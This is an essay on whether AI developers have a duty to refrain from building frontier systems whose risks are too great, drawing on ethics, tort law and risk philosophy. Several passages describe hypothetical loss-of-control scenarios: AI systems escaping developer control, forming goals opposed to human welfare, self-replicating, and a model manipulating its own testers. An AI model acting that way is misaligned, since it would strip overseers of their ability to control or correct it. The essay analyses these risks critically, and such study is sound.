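# Whether AI developers have a duty not to build systems whose risks are too great

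## The argument, and what it asks of a developer

Engineers and manufacturers are responsible for the foreseeable harm their products cause. Some philosophers and scientists extend this responsibility to artificial intelligence (AI) and further conclude that a developer (a company, team or person that designs and trains an AI system) sometimes has a duty not to build a system at all. The duty applies when the system would expose other people to grave danger and no safeguard would reduce that danger enough. The debate mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. The worst harm considered is existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future.

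### The taxi at the bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) asks readers to imagine riding in a taxi with their two closest relatives. A canal bridge ahead has begun to lift for a ship, and the driver, annoyed at the delay, asks whether he should try to jump it. The jump would save five minutes, at a 1% probability of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was about to decide whether to release GPT-5. Both men mean well, and in both cases the possible disaster is many orders of magnitude worse than the hoped-for result is good.

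Häggström then names three differences. The passenger knows the probability of a crash, while nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability that a new AI model causes a catastrophe. The stakes in the AI case are far larger on both sides, with all the good that GPT-5 might do instead of five minutes saved, and eight billion lives at risk instead of four. And the driver asks the people whose lives he would risk, whereas Altman has asked very few or none of the people whose lives he would risk. On his blog Häggström calls the AI companies' conduct a "unilateral moral trespass against humanity". He thinks all three differences make Altman's obligation to hold back greater than the driver's.

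The missing permission does seem to support his conclusion, but the other two differences support it less firmly. When nobody can give a reliable probability, the true one may as easily be well below 1% as above it. A larger benefit is normally a reason to accept more risk. Each difference therefore needs a further premise before it counts against release. The taxi case also has no rival driver waiting to take the same family over the same bridge.

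OpenAI released GPT-5 that same month and no catastrophe followed. That does not show that the release was morally acceptable, because a driver who jumps his car over a gap has gambled with his passengers' lives even if he lands safely. Philosophers use the term "risk imposition" for exposing other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs.

### The argument in steps

Behind the comparison lies an argument with five premises.

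1. Makers answer for the harm that their creations may foreseeably do.
2. Other people have a claim against anyone who would expose them to grave risk without their consent or a sufficient justification.
3. Above some level of risk, if no safeguard lowers it, a maker can honour that claim only by not building.
4. This system is above that level, or nobody can show that it is below it.
5. Neither the system's benefits nor the conduct of rivals justifies going ahead.

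So the developer must refrain from building this system.

In slides for an ethics webinar, Häggström offers a blunter version as a candidate ethical principle. His advice to anyone about to build something they worry might kill all humans is "back off and don't build it", whatever a neighbour may be building. This rule is too broad, since people can worry about anything, and Häggström accepts in his paper that a 10⁻³⁰ probability of ending civilisation would hardly matter. The numbered version is therefore based on the level of risk rather than on worry.

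Some of the premises are also recognized outside philosophy. The Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics (ACM, 2018) says that computing professionals should avoid harm, and that those responsible for unintended harm must undo or mitigate it as far as they can. Nobody can undo an extinction, so for the gravest harms a duty of this kind has to require people to act before the harm occurs.

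AI companies have endorsed something close to step 3. In May 2024, 16 of them, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, pledged to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The pledge is voluntary, and its text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), leaves it mainly to the companies to judge whether the remaining risk stays below the thresholds.

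Step 4 joins two claims with an "or", and they need different support. If the evidence puts a system above the line, step 3 applies directly. If nobody can show that the system is below the line, step 3 does not yet apply, because the risk may still be small. To cover this second case, the argument needs a rule about the burden of proof. Häggström's rule is that developers should have to demonstrate convincingly, before deployment, that the risk is small. The ACM's code has a milder rule, which Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* quotes in full. If people cannot reliably predict a system's future risks, they must reassess them frequently during use, "or it should not be deployed".

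Häggström gives two examples of people going ahead without such proof. Physicists on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. A report by three of them, dated 1946, found ignition very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable". The project had already held its first test in July 1945. In 2023 OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 concluded that the model was probably not yet able to replicate itself and gather resources on its own, but added that the risks needed further research. OpenAI released the model. Neither gamble ended in disaster, and physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited. But the examples show that capable people who are aware of a possible catastrophe will go ahead when they think it is unlikely, without having ruled it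 out.

### Duties and consequences

Steps 2 and 3 use the language of deontology, or duty-based ethics, the view that some acts are wrong because of what they do to someone, even when they would do more good overall. Consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome or, under uncertainty, the best expected outcome. To find an act's expected value, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results.

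Suppose a developer could release a system that would save 200 million people from fatal diseases, with a 1% chance that it instead kills all eight billion people alive. The expected gain is 198 million lives (99% of 200 million), and the expected loss is 80 million (1% of eight billion). A consequentialist who counts only these lives must favour release. On a duty-based view, release can still be wrong, because saving the sick does not justify risking the lives of billions of people who never agreed to it and have no fatal disease to be cured of.

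In this example, the choice the consequentialist considers moral is also the dangerous one. The philosopher William D'Alessandro makes the same distinction about the conduct of AI systems themselves. He separates the goal that their decisions follow appropriate ethical norms from the goal that those decisions not unduly harm or endanger people.

Both consequentialists and deontologists can favor building a system in some cases and refraining in others. At a 3% chance of extinction, the same calculation gives 240 million expected deaths against 194 million people saved, so the consequentialist forbids the release too. A consequentialist who also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent will usually forbid it at much lower probabilities. Consequentialists can therefore reject step 2 as it stands and still reach the conclusion when the expected harm outweighs the expected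 benefit. Few deontologists think that the claim against risk is absolute, and step 2 itself allows for a sufficient justification.

Much then depends on whose lives are included in the sum. Utilitarians, as AI Frontiers' polemical guest commentary *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) uses the term, are consequentialists who want the largest total wellbeing across all sentient beings. If AI systems could be sentient and much happier than people, a utilitarian might accept a risk of human extinction for the sake of a future full of them. The commentary accuses people in influential posts at AI companies of having such leanings. Its evidence is mostly personal ties and public remarks, plus one researcher's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals would be comfortable with extinction on these grounds. It also concedes that the people it names may not endorse extinction. The commentary identifies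 a real implication of utilitarianism, but it is weak evidence about how AI companies make decisions.

### What the argument covers

The argument applies only to systems whose risks are too great, so a safeguard that reduces a system's risks enough removes the objection to building it. Ordinary translation software is far below the level of risk at which the argument applies. Even proposals for outright bans tend to be conditional. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a treaty to postpone superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks), possibly for decades. It refers to a public statement from late 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, that called for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and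 until the public clearly supports building it.

One argument would make the condition much harder to meet. Most work on the ethics of advanced AI concerns alignment, the problem of making systems pursue goals consistent with human values. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that whether to build artificial general intelligence at all is a logically prior question. If general intelligence is dangerous by its nature, as its evolutionary record might suggest, good alignment would not be enough to make a generally intelligent system safe. But the paper treats the evolutionary value of general intelligence as an open question at best. The argument is therefore a reason for caution about generally intelligent systems, but it falls well short of proving that all of them are too risky to build.

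The two dangers that dominate the discussion are loss of control and misuse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how people might lose control. AI systems help to build successively better AI systems, until people share the world with agents far more intelligent than they are and can no longer determine their own future. Häggström adds that unless developers make sure such a system's goals match human values, it may form very different goals and put them before human welfare. Misuse can cause harm even if the system has no such goals. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, adopts a definition of dangerous capabilities that includes weapons development and cyber-offence, whether the harm comes from malicious people, misaligned systems or plain failure. The same ability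 to break into computers can thus be used by a criminal or by a system that has escaped its developers' control.

"Refrain" also covers several ways of deliberately holding back a system that one could build. The strongest is to refuse the project at the outset, as a company or as an engineer asked to work on it. A company may also halt a training run partway, or complete the model and keep it in-house. The mildest option is to postpone a release until the company has finished its tests. These choices leave different risks in place. Withholding a model from release keeps it away from most would-be criminals, provided that nobody steals it. It does less to prevent loss of control, since, as Häggström points out, the company must run the model internally to test it, and a model skilled at manipulation could manipulate the testers.

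### What each step leaves to decide

Someone can accept the form of the argument and still dispute any of its premises. Each one leaves a question open.

1. How far does a maker's responsibility reach when other people, or nobody in particular, bring about the harm? Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort scenarios of human extinction by who intends the killing: states, institutions, individuals, the AI itself, or no one. In their unintended scenario machines gradually take over the economy, farming stops being profitable and most remaining people starve. Many firms contribute and none aims at the result.
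2. What would count as consent, or as a sufficient justification, when the people at risk number eight billion? A veto for each of them would in effect prohibit any project that affects many people, as Häggström concedes.
3. Where does the line lie, and who draws it? *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still counts among the unsolved problems how to define acceptable risk in a way that has a meaningful connection to actual harms.
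4. What may a developer conclude about a system when nobody can put a trustworthy number on the danger? Doubt cuts against the critics of AI companies too. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, examine the tacit assumptions beneath claims of existential risk from AI, and a reader who rejects those assumptions will not grant that the system is above the line.
5. Can the good that a system would do, perhaps including protection against other catastrophes, justify the risk? And does it matter that a competitor may build the same thing? Häggström thinks that rivalry explains the companies' behaviour without excusing it, while a developer who believes itself more careful than its rivals will say that stepping aside makes everyone less safe.

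If all five premises hold, the developer still has to choose a form of restraint that removes the danger, and find a way to maintain it despite financial and competitive pressure.

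## Establish what makers answer for

Few people reject the first premise outright. If a manufacturer sells a ladder knowing that a rung will break, he is responsible for the resulting injury. People start to disagree when someone uses the premise to argue that a maker should not make something at all. Writers on technology have offered at least four grounds for a maker's responsibility, and only some of them support a duty that strong.

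### Four grounds for responsibility

The German-American philosopher Hans Jonas (1903–1993) derived responsibility from power. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in German in 1979), he observed that earlier moral philosophy dealt mostly with people close to each other in time and place, because human action reached little further. Modern technology can permanently damage the conditions of human life. Jonas concluded that people who hold such power have a new duty to act so that the effects of their action are compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". His model is a parent's duty to a newborn, who has agreed to nothing and can offer nothing in return. The parent must care for the child because its life depends on the parent. Future generations depend on people alive today in the same one-sided way.

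Jonas's ground for responsibility leads almost directly to a duty not to build such systems, because offering compensation cannot give anyone the right to end humanity. He addressed his imperative to public policy rather than private conduct because he thought private acts were too small to affect the survival of the species. That reason does not exempt a company that trains a system capable of ending human control over the future, since the company acts on the larger scale. A harder problem is that the imperative concerns effects and does not settle how probable a bad effect must be to rule out an act (Jonas had a separate rule for that, which gives more weight to bad forecasts). People can also disagree about which kinds of life count as "genuine".

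Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came to the question through his own program. In 1966 he published ELIZA, a simple imitation of a psychotherapist, and he was disturbed when people confided in it and some psychiatrists looked forward to automated therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people ought not to make computers do certain things, even if computers can do them. He thought it wrong to give a machine tasks that demand human wisdom or respect, such as judging in court, however well it performs them. Separately, he thought nobody should pursue applications with side effects that people can neither undo nor fully foresee, unless they meet a pressing need that nothing else could readily meet.

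Weizenbaum's objection about side effects is the one that bears on grave risk, and it puts the burden on the builder to prove that a system meets a pressing human need. It is also hard to apply. Weizenbaum doubted that automatic speech recognition met such a need and expected it to make eavesdropping easier. It did, but it also helps people who cannot type, and in 1976 nobody could have weighed that benefit against the harm with much confidence.

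Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, went further in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in April 2000. He feared that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology would let much smaller groups cause destruction comparable to that of nuclear weapons, which had required rare materials and the resources of a large government. He called on researchers to give up the most dangerous work. He thought the history of the atomic scientists showed the need to take "personal responsibility" before a process gains its own momentum. He later suggested that scientists refuse to work on technologies that could cause harm.

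The legal scholar John McGinnis replied that such abstention would fail because governments would pressure scientists, profits would tempt them, and they often could not tell which research would lead to harm. But scientists can have a duty even if pressure and temptation lead them to break it. The point about foresight is more serious because nearly all technology has the "potential to cause harm." Joy's rule therefore needs a way to identify the research that a scientist has specific reason to fear.

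The American philosopher Rivka Weinberg's theory of parental responsibility gives a more exact account of what a person answers for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Donation and Sale of Human Eggs and Sperm* (2017), her "Hazmat Theory" holds that people who control materials posing grave risks to others are liable for the consequences, whatever precautions they take. The owner of a pet lion is liable for the damage it does even if he built an excellent cage. Weinberg counts sperm and eggs as hazardous materials because their union can produce a needy person. Public Discourse quotes her as saying that those who risk that union "assume the costs (and rewards) of that risky activity".

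A trained AI model fits this theory fairly well, since the developer controls it and may know it is dangerous. The developer would then be liable even without intending harm or being careless. But Weinberg's theory is about who is responsible for the results. People may have children if they accept the duties of parenthood, and they can avoid those duties by abstaining from the acts that create children. Likewise, nothing in the theory so far requires lion owners to give up their lions if they are willing to accept responsibility for them.

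Professional duty is narrower, because people take it on by joining a profession. The ACM's 2018 Code of Ethics binds the association's members. Its section 2.5 is the source of the milder burden of proof mentioned earlier, and it also calls for "extraordinary care" to identify and mitigate risks in machine learning. If a system's "future risks cannot be reliably predicted", members must frequently reassess its risk as it "evolves in use, or it should not be deployed".

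The Code's "or" allows a developer who cannot predict a system's risks to deploy it anyway, provided that he keeps reassessing them. This is sensible when the first failures are small enough for someone to notice and correct. If the first serious failure could kill millions of people or put the system beyond anyone's control, reassessment afterwards comes too late, and only the rule against deployment offers any protection. Even that rule leaves a company free to train the model and use it internally. The Code also states that it is "not an algorithm for solving ethical problems".

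### Paying for damage and abstaining

Weinberg's lion shows the main gap in the argument. In everyday morality and in law, being responsible for something usually means taking care with it and compensating for any damage it does, and seldom means not having it at all.

In American law, someone who carries on an "abnormally dangerous activity" can be liable for the resulting harm even after taking "the utmost care" to prevent it. This rule, a form of strict liability, appears in section 519 of the second edition of the Restatement of Torts, a summary of the law on civil wrongs that legal scholars, judges and practitioners wrote and many US courts follow. Under the more usual rule of negligence, the victim has to show that the defendant was careless. Strict liability under section 519 covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous, so a firm that stores dynamite is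 liable under this rule for an explosion but not for a crate dropped on a visitor's foot.

Section 520 lists six factors for a court to weigh:

- how high the risk of some harm is
- how great the harm is likely to be
- whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk
- how uncommon the activity is
- how badly it suits the place where the defendant carries it on
- how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community

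A court that finds an activity abnormally dangerous under these sections makes the defendant pay for the harm, but that finding doesn't itself require him to stop. In *Koos v. Roth*, a 1982 Oregon case about a farmer's field fire, the judges drew on an older ruling about stored explosives, under which anyone who engages in so dangerous an activity, "useful though it be", becomes an insurer of the people around him. Open Casebook's *Strict Liability*, a text for law students, says such activities must "pay as they go". Section 826(b) of the Restatement applies much the same idea to nuisance. If a factory seriously harms its neighbours but could compensate them and stay in business, it may be acting unreasonably only by failing to compensate them.

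The third edition has a shorter test. Section 20, which Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability* reproduces in part, requires a "foreseeable and highly significant risk" of physical harm that remains even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. The activity must also not be one of common usage, so, oddly, a dangerous activity can escape strict liability by becoming popular. Whether AI would escape this way depends on how a court describes the activity, because millions of people use chatbots but very few companies train frontier models.

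A developer could say in its defence that it accepts responsibility, takes every precaution and will pay for any damage, and that the law requires nothing more of a dynamite company. Anyone arguing for a duty not to build must therefore show that compensation would be inadequate in this case.

Payment compensates victims, and the prospect of paying discourages activities that do more harm than good. Both effects depend on the defendant being able to pay. A developer cannot pay out more than its total assets, so if an accident would do more harm than that, the developer's expected payment is smaller than other people's expected loss. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of an accident that would do $10 trillion of damage. Other people's expected loss is $100 billion, but the developer's expected payment is at most $10 billion. A project that earns the developer $50 billion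 is therefore still attractive to it, even though the expected loss to others is twice what it earns.

A developer that could not pay for the harm its system might cause does not always have to refrain from building it, though. A legislature can require insurance or commit public funds to cover the risk. The United States did something like this for nuclear power in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which capped the liability of reactor operators and provided for compensation beyond their private insurance. Congress knew that the operators could not cover the worst accident and let them build anyway, but a developer cannot make that decision on the public's behalf.

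Insurance does not help with harm that no amount of money could repair. After human extinction there would be no victims to compensate and no court to order payment. People who had permanently lost control of their future might survive to make a claim, but they could not enforce it. The maker can answer for such harms only beforehand, by reducing the risk or by not building. Similarly, judges generally grant an injunction, which is an order to do or stop doing something, only when money would be an inadequate remedy. The Open Casebook mentions in passing that when it is hard to establish how to do a thing right, "perhaps the proper answer is not to do it at all".

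Drivers and builders expose others to some risk of death every day, and hardly anyone thinks they must all stop, even though death is irreparable, at least for the person who dies. So a risk of irreparable harm does not by itself make an activity wrong. It does mean that the maker cannot justify the activity by promising to make good the harm, and needs another justification, such as the consent of the people at risk or a risk small enough to be tolerable. Step 1 can therefore support a duty to abstain only together with steps 2 and 3.

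### Misuse and the user's guilt

A developer may still deny that the harm would be its own doing. If a criminal uses a model to build a weapon, the criminal is the one who attacks people. In *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, Trusilo and Danks (2024) consider the usual comparison, that nobody blames a hammer manufacturer for what a buyer does with the hammer.

Their answer is that people are responsible for what they could reasonably have foreseen, even if they did not intend it. They imagine an evil machine that kills a random person if someone takes ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds. A man who doesn't know about the machine may cause a death by breathing, but he is not to blame for it. If he throws a rock at someone's head, he is to blame even if he refuses to think about where it will land. Trusilo and Danks apply this to civilian AI in armed conflict. The software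 company Palantir has demonstrated a battlefield assistant that used an open language model from the research group EleutherAI. Trusilo and Danks find no evidence that EleutherAI built the model for any such purpose, but they argue that military use of this kind is foreseeable for almost all civilian AI.

Foreseeability alone does not distinguish hammers from dangerous AI systems, because a hammer manufacturer can be quite sure that at least one of its millions of buyers will use a hammer to attack someone. The most plausible differences are how bad the misuse could be and how much the product adds to what the attacker could do without it. A man without a hammer can pick up a stone, but a system that guides an untrained person through making a biological weapon might supply nearly everything he lacked. Trusilo and Danks come close to this point when they argue that AI multiplies the power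 of other technologies. Flight technology enables a missile to fly, while an AI system can also help design new missiles and choose their targets.

None of this reduces the criminal's guilt. If a shopkeeper sells a gun to a customer who has just said he plans to murder someone, the shopkeeper shares responsibility for the killing, but the murderer is no less guilty.

Trusilo and Danks think developers may meet their responsibility by taking steps to make the foreseeable harm less likely. They propose testing a system's capabilities from several perspectives, embedding a digital watermark in its weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and monitoring and reporting its use in conflicts. These are reasonable measures for the harms they have in mind, but they may be too little for a catastrophe, since a watermark mainly helps investigators work out afterwards whose model was involved.

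Contracts have a similar weakness. Developers commonly make their customers promise not to misuse a model, but that promise does not transfer the developer's responsibility to the customer. In the debate about parents, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits a philosopher named Brandt with distinguishing between delegating a duty and transferring it. Parents who send a child to school delegate the teaching, but they must still find out whether the child is learning and step in if not. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can supervise customers in this way. If it instead publishes the weights for anyone to download, it gives up most of its ability to check or step in, so it has to be satisfied that the danger is acceptable before it publishes.

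### When the system acts on its own

The loss-of-control scenarios involve no criminal user, so the developer may say that the system itself did the harm, through behaviour that nobody programmed or could predict. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a report funded by OpenAI, uses the term "responsibility gap" for a situation in which no agent can be held accountable for a harmful action. The report is about AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out complex actions with little supervision.

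The defence relies on a familiar idea. If a man leaves a ladder in his garden and a burglar climbs it, the burglar's free decision shifts responsibility for the theft from the man to him. But this is largely because the burglar can be held to account for his decision. A lion also decides for itself whom to bite, but it can't be held to account. Unless an AI system can be, it resembles the lion more than the burglar.

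Unpredictability is a weaker excuse when a developer can foresee the kind of failure a system might have. A lion's owner knows that lions attack people, even if he cannot predict which visitor his lion will attack or when. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 shows that the company had foreseen self-replication as a kind of failure, whether or not it could foresee the details.

Developers also choose much of how an agent will behave. Clatterbuck and colleagues use attitudes to risk as their example. One bet on a fair coin pays 10 on heads and loses 1 on tails. Another pays 1,000,010 on heads and loses 1,000,001 on tails. Both have an expected value of 4.5, so an agent that maximizes expected value is indifferent between them, though most people would refuse the second. A developer can make an agent copy its user's attitude to risk or can set its own limits on the risks the agent takes. If a developer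 builds an agent that takes bets like the second with other people's property, the developer has some responsibility for the losses, even though the agent placed the bets.

The objection would be stronger if AI systems became full moral agents. Parents are not normally responsible for their adult children's crimes, and a developer might claim the same exemption. But a developer has far more influence over a system's character than parents have over a child's, and can run thousands of copies of the system at once. More importantly, a developer that had good reason to expect grave danger when it decided to build the system is responsible for exposing people to that danger, even if the system later acts freely.

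A responsibility gap, where one really exists, may even be a reason for restraint, because the people exposed to a danger have a further reason to object to its creation if nobody will be accountable for it.

### Thousands of contributors

The last objection is that no one in particular is the maker. Researchers publish the methods, chip companies supply the hardware, hundreds or thousands of employees write the code and prepare the data, and investors pay for the work. Each contributes a little and can say that the others are responsible.

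Philosophers of parenthood call a version of this the "too many parents" problem. Tim Bayne objected that if causing a child to exist makes someone a parent, then grandparents are parents of their grandchildren too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two replies. On James Lindemann Nelson's account, a parent must be a close cause of the child's existence as well as a necessary one. David Benatar's account requires autonomous control over the reproductive material, which grandparents normally lack. Either test would excuse the author of an old research paper on neural networks, but not the executives who decide whether a training run goes ahead.

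The engineers are a harder case. Jason Hanna pointed out that fertility doctors are close causes of a child's existence and handle the sperm and eggs themselves, often with more control than the donor has, yet nobody considers them parents. He suggested exempting people who act on behalf of someone else, as employees do, if they have reasonable assurance that the employer will meet any resulting obligations. A worker whose assigned task produces pollution has no special duty to clean it up if the company breaks its promise to do so. *Causal parenthood and the ethics of gamete donation* argues that a similar point applies to Weinberg's theory.

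In AI, this exemption covers most employees most of the time. An engineer at a solvent company may leave it to the company to pay for ordinary damage. But the exemption depends on the assurance, and no company can credibly assure anyone that it will compensate for an existential catastrophe. Employees who have reason to think the system they are building carries such a risk lose the exemption for that risk. The same is true of a company that builds a dangerous system for a government or another client, because the client cannot give the assurance either.

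A large staff is no excuse when the possible harm is large enough, because each person's share of the responsibility is still not negligible. If the 80 million expected deaths in the earlier example are divided equally among 4,000 employees, each share is 20,000 deaths. Equal shares are a crude measure. An engineer who resigns may also be replaced, but what her refusal achieves is a separate question.

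An individual employee should usually do something less drastic than resign. The ACM's Code acknowledges that people can cause harm while carrying out assigned duties. It requires members to report signs of risk, and says they may have to "blow the whistle" if their leaders do nothing. They should assess the situation carefully before reporting, because misguided reports can also do harm.

The objection succeeds in cases like Critch and Tsimerman's unintended scenario, where no single product is fatal and no board ever faces a decision that would prevent the outcome. Each firm may have a duty to support common rules, but it is hard to say which of them had a duty not to build. Step 1 works best where a single company can see the danger in a particular system and has the power to stop it.

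### Wrongs to the system itself

Some philosophers argue that a developer could wrong the system it creates as well as people. Weinberg's theory lends some support to this view, since it holds that parents owe care to the needy person who results from their hazardous material.

Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza start from the principle that two beings can deserve different degrees of moral consideration only if they differ in some relevant way. They then claim that there could be AI systems that differ from human beings in no relevant way, and conclude that such systems would deserve similar consideration. The second claim is controversial because many people suspect that no machine could be conscious. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, also answers the objection that an AI would have weaker claims on people because it owes them its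 existence. He thinks people would owe a humanlike AI more than they owe a human stranger, because they would be responsible for its existence and largely for whether it was happy or miserable.

More likely, nobody will know whether a system is a person. If people then grant it full rights, they may sacrifice real human interests for something that has no interests, but if they refuse, they may be enslaving or killing persons. Schwitzgebel and Garza have proposed that developers avoid this dilemma by not creating systems whose moral status is unclear. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* draws the weaker conclusion that AI research need not stop, but that whoever creates a new kind of intelligent being must secure the conditions in which it can flourish.

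In *AAAI* (short for "an argument against artificial intelligence"), Sander Beckers argues for a ban on developing conscious AI. He addresses people who already believe that AI could become far more intelligent than humans and that it could suffer. If a machine's intelligence can far exceed the human level, he sees no reason to assume that its suffering cannot. Torturing two identical agents also causes more suffering than torturing one, though together they may be no more intelligent than one alone. A fault in software running in billions of copies might therefore cause more suffering than all of human history, perhaps before anyone noticed.

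Beckers considers the objection that everything people do might eventually lead to extreme suffering. He answers that this particular suffering is certain not to occur if nobody tries to build such an AI. Human suffering can be ruled out only by human extinction. He also considers the objection that an AI might equally experience extreme pleasure, and answers that avoiding suffering matters more than creating pleasure. Many people share that intuition, but many utilitarians reject it, and his case is much weaker without it. He also acknowledges that his argument is conditional on two starting beliefs, both of which he considers highly controversial.

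The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger holds a similar position. Beckers quotes his principle that people should not create or even risk conscious suffering in artificial agents "unless we have good reasons to do so". In 2021 Metzinger proposed a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it.

These arguments can support the same restraint as the argument from danger to people, but they apply to different systems. A conscious program confined to a single computer might suffer terribly without threatening anyone, and a superintelligence could kill everyone without being conscious, in which case it could not be wronged. The remedies also differ and may conflict. Confining a system, monitoring it constantly and keeping the ability to delete it all make people safer, but if the system is a person, these may be among the worst things its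 makers could do to it.

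## Ask what is owed to the people put at risk

Step 2 gives people a claim against anyone who would put them in grave danger without their consent or a sufficient justification. Hardly any philosopher accepts the simpler view that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others at all, because it would forbid almost everything people do. That view would also make the case against building dangerous AI easy to make, since no developer has asked all eight billion people for permission.

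### A right that forbids too much

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a probability of harm can be and still violate someone's rights. A strict answer is that any probability does, however small. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives the example of a man who drives through your town. He slightly raises the chance that he will kill you, so by this answer you could forbid him to drive there. You could also stop airlines from flying over your house, and your neighbours could stop you from heating it with coal. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis.

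Machines would have the same problem. D'Alessandro, in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, points out that an AI system forbidden to do anything with a nonzero chance of causing serious harm could not act at all. He also discusses a more extreme argument by Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill that if, as many deontologists believe, harming is much worse than failing to benefit and causing harm is worse than allowing it, people should do as little as possible. Stopping a friend for a chat, for example, can change when people conceive children, and therefore which children exist. Whoever stopped to chat is then a partial cause of every harm those children suffer or commit.

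Mogensen and MacAskill want deontologists to reconsider their principles, not to do this. D'Alessandro agrees with the philosopher Charlotte Unruh's reply that causing harm is no worse than allowing it when the behaviour, judged beforehand, doesn't raise anyone's risk. A chat in the street doesn't make anyone's prospects worse, but releasing a system that might kill everyone does, so this exemption doesn't cover it.

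An obvious fix is to apply the right only to risks above some probability. Nozick doubted that the natural-rights tradition could do this in a principled way. In that tradition, stealing even "a penny or a pin" violates the owner's rights, and if no harm is too small to count, there is no evident reason why some probabilities should be. Hansson agrees that any limit would have to come from outside the theory. D'Alessandro adds that a limit gives no guidance to someone who must choose between two acts that both exceed it, such as killing a thousand people and killing everyone. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* concludes that the problem "seems fatal" for the right without an adequate account of the limit.

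That conclusion matters most for small risks. The paralysis problem shows that people may impose some small risks on each other, but not that a company may impose a 10% risk of death on everybody. Some risks are clearly too great, even if nobody can say exactly where the limit is.

### Weighing the right against the benefit

McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, accepts the right but denies that it is absolute. He borrows his reasoning from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. Suppose a woman is away and her neighbour needs a little of her medicine to save his life. He may take it, but he owes her compensation, which would be hard to explain if he had not infringed a right of hers. If she needed the medicine to save her own life, he would not be permitted to take it. So whether someone may infringe a right depends on how much good the infringement does and how much worse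 off it makes the person who holds it.

To apply this to risk, McCarthy measures the burden on a person by multiplying the harm by its probability. A 10% chance of a ten-unit harm, a 1% chance of a 100-unit harm and a certain one-unit harm are all equal burdens. The heavier the burden, the more good the act must do. Most everyday activities pass this test easily. Speeding usually fails it, but may pass when the driver is taking a critically injured person to hospital. Exposing someone to high levels of radiation would normally be wrong however much good it did.

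In McCarthy's most awkward case, a man drives through the country for pleasure and imposes a one-in-a-million risk of death on Jones, who lives near the road. This seems clearly permissible. But many people would object if the man got the same pleasure from playing Russian roulette on Jones with a million-chamber gun and one bullet, even though the risk to Jones would be the same. McCarthy replies that a theory of rights can also take account of what a person intends. Intent adds little to the case against AI companies, because they do not aim to endanger anyone. The size of the risk matters much more. A 1% chance of extinction imposes on every person alive 10,000 times the risk that the driver imposes on Jones.

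The benefits of an advanced AI system might be large enough to outweigh even that, so McCarthy's theory does not settle the question by itself. The kind of benefit may also matter. In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, Knutsson (2025) thinks a risk of great harm is especially hard to justify for the sake of a "pure benefit", one that doesn't reduce anything bad. A driver may slightly endanger pedestrians to save an injured passenger from chronic pain, but not just to make someone's pleasure more intense. Knutsson also thinks it worse when the person deciding gets the benefit and someone else faces the risk without a say. Developers can reply that their systems may cure diseases, which would not be a pure benefit. But the developers would also make a great deal of money, and the people at risk had no part in the decision.

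People who would impose a risk have rights too. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, argues that an ethics of risk must consider both sides, since a rule that only protected people from danger would leave nobody free to act. This is a good defence of driving but a weaker defence of training a frontier model, because a person forbidden to train one still has nearly all of an ordinary person's freedom.

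The right described so far protects people from a chance of harm, but it isn't obvious what someone has lost if the harm never comes. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek answers that risk takes away safe options. If someone hides a trap on one of several paths through a wood, a walker has fewer safe paths, even if she takes another one. This would explain why the passengers in Häggström's taxi can complain after a safe landing. A risk of extinction is worse than the trap in this respect, because it leaves nobody a safe option.

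### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson starts from the same right as McCarthy and asks when it can be overridden. He calls this the exemption problem and tries one rule after another to solve it.

Ordinary risk analysis permits a risk whenever its total benefits outweigh its total risks. Hansson rejects this because it allows people to endanger one person for the benefit of another. In his example, gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The managers can send in the only competent repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas and expose 10,000 neighbours to a 0.1% chance of death each. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if they send him and 10 if they don't. Hansson thinks a rational person could still refuse to send him, because sending him would be unfair and infringe his rights.

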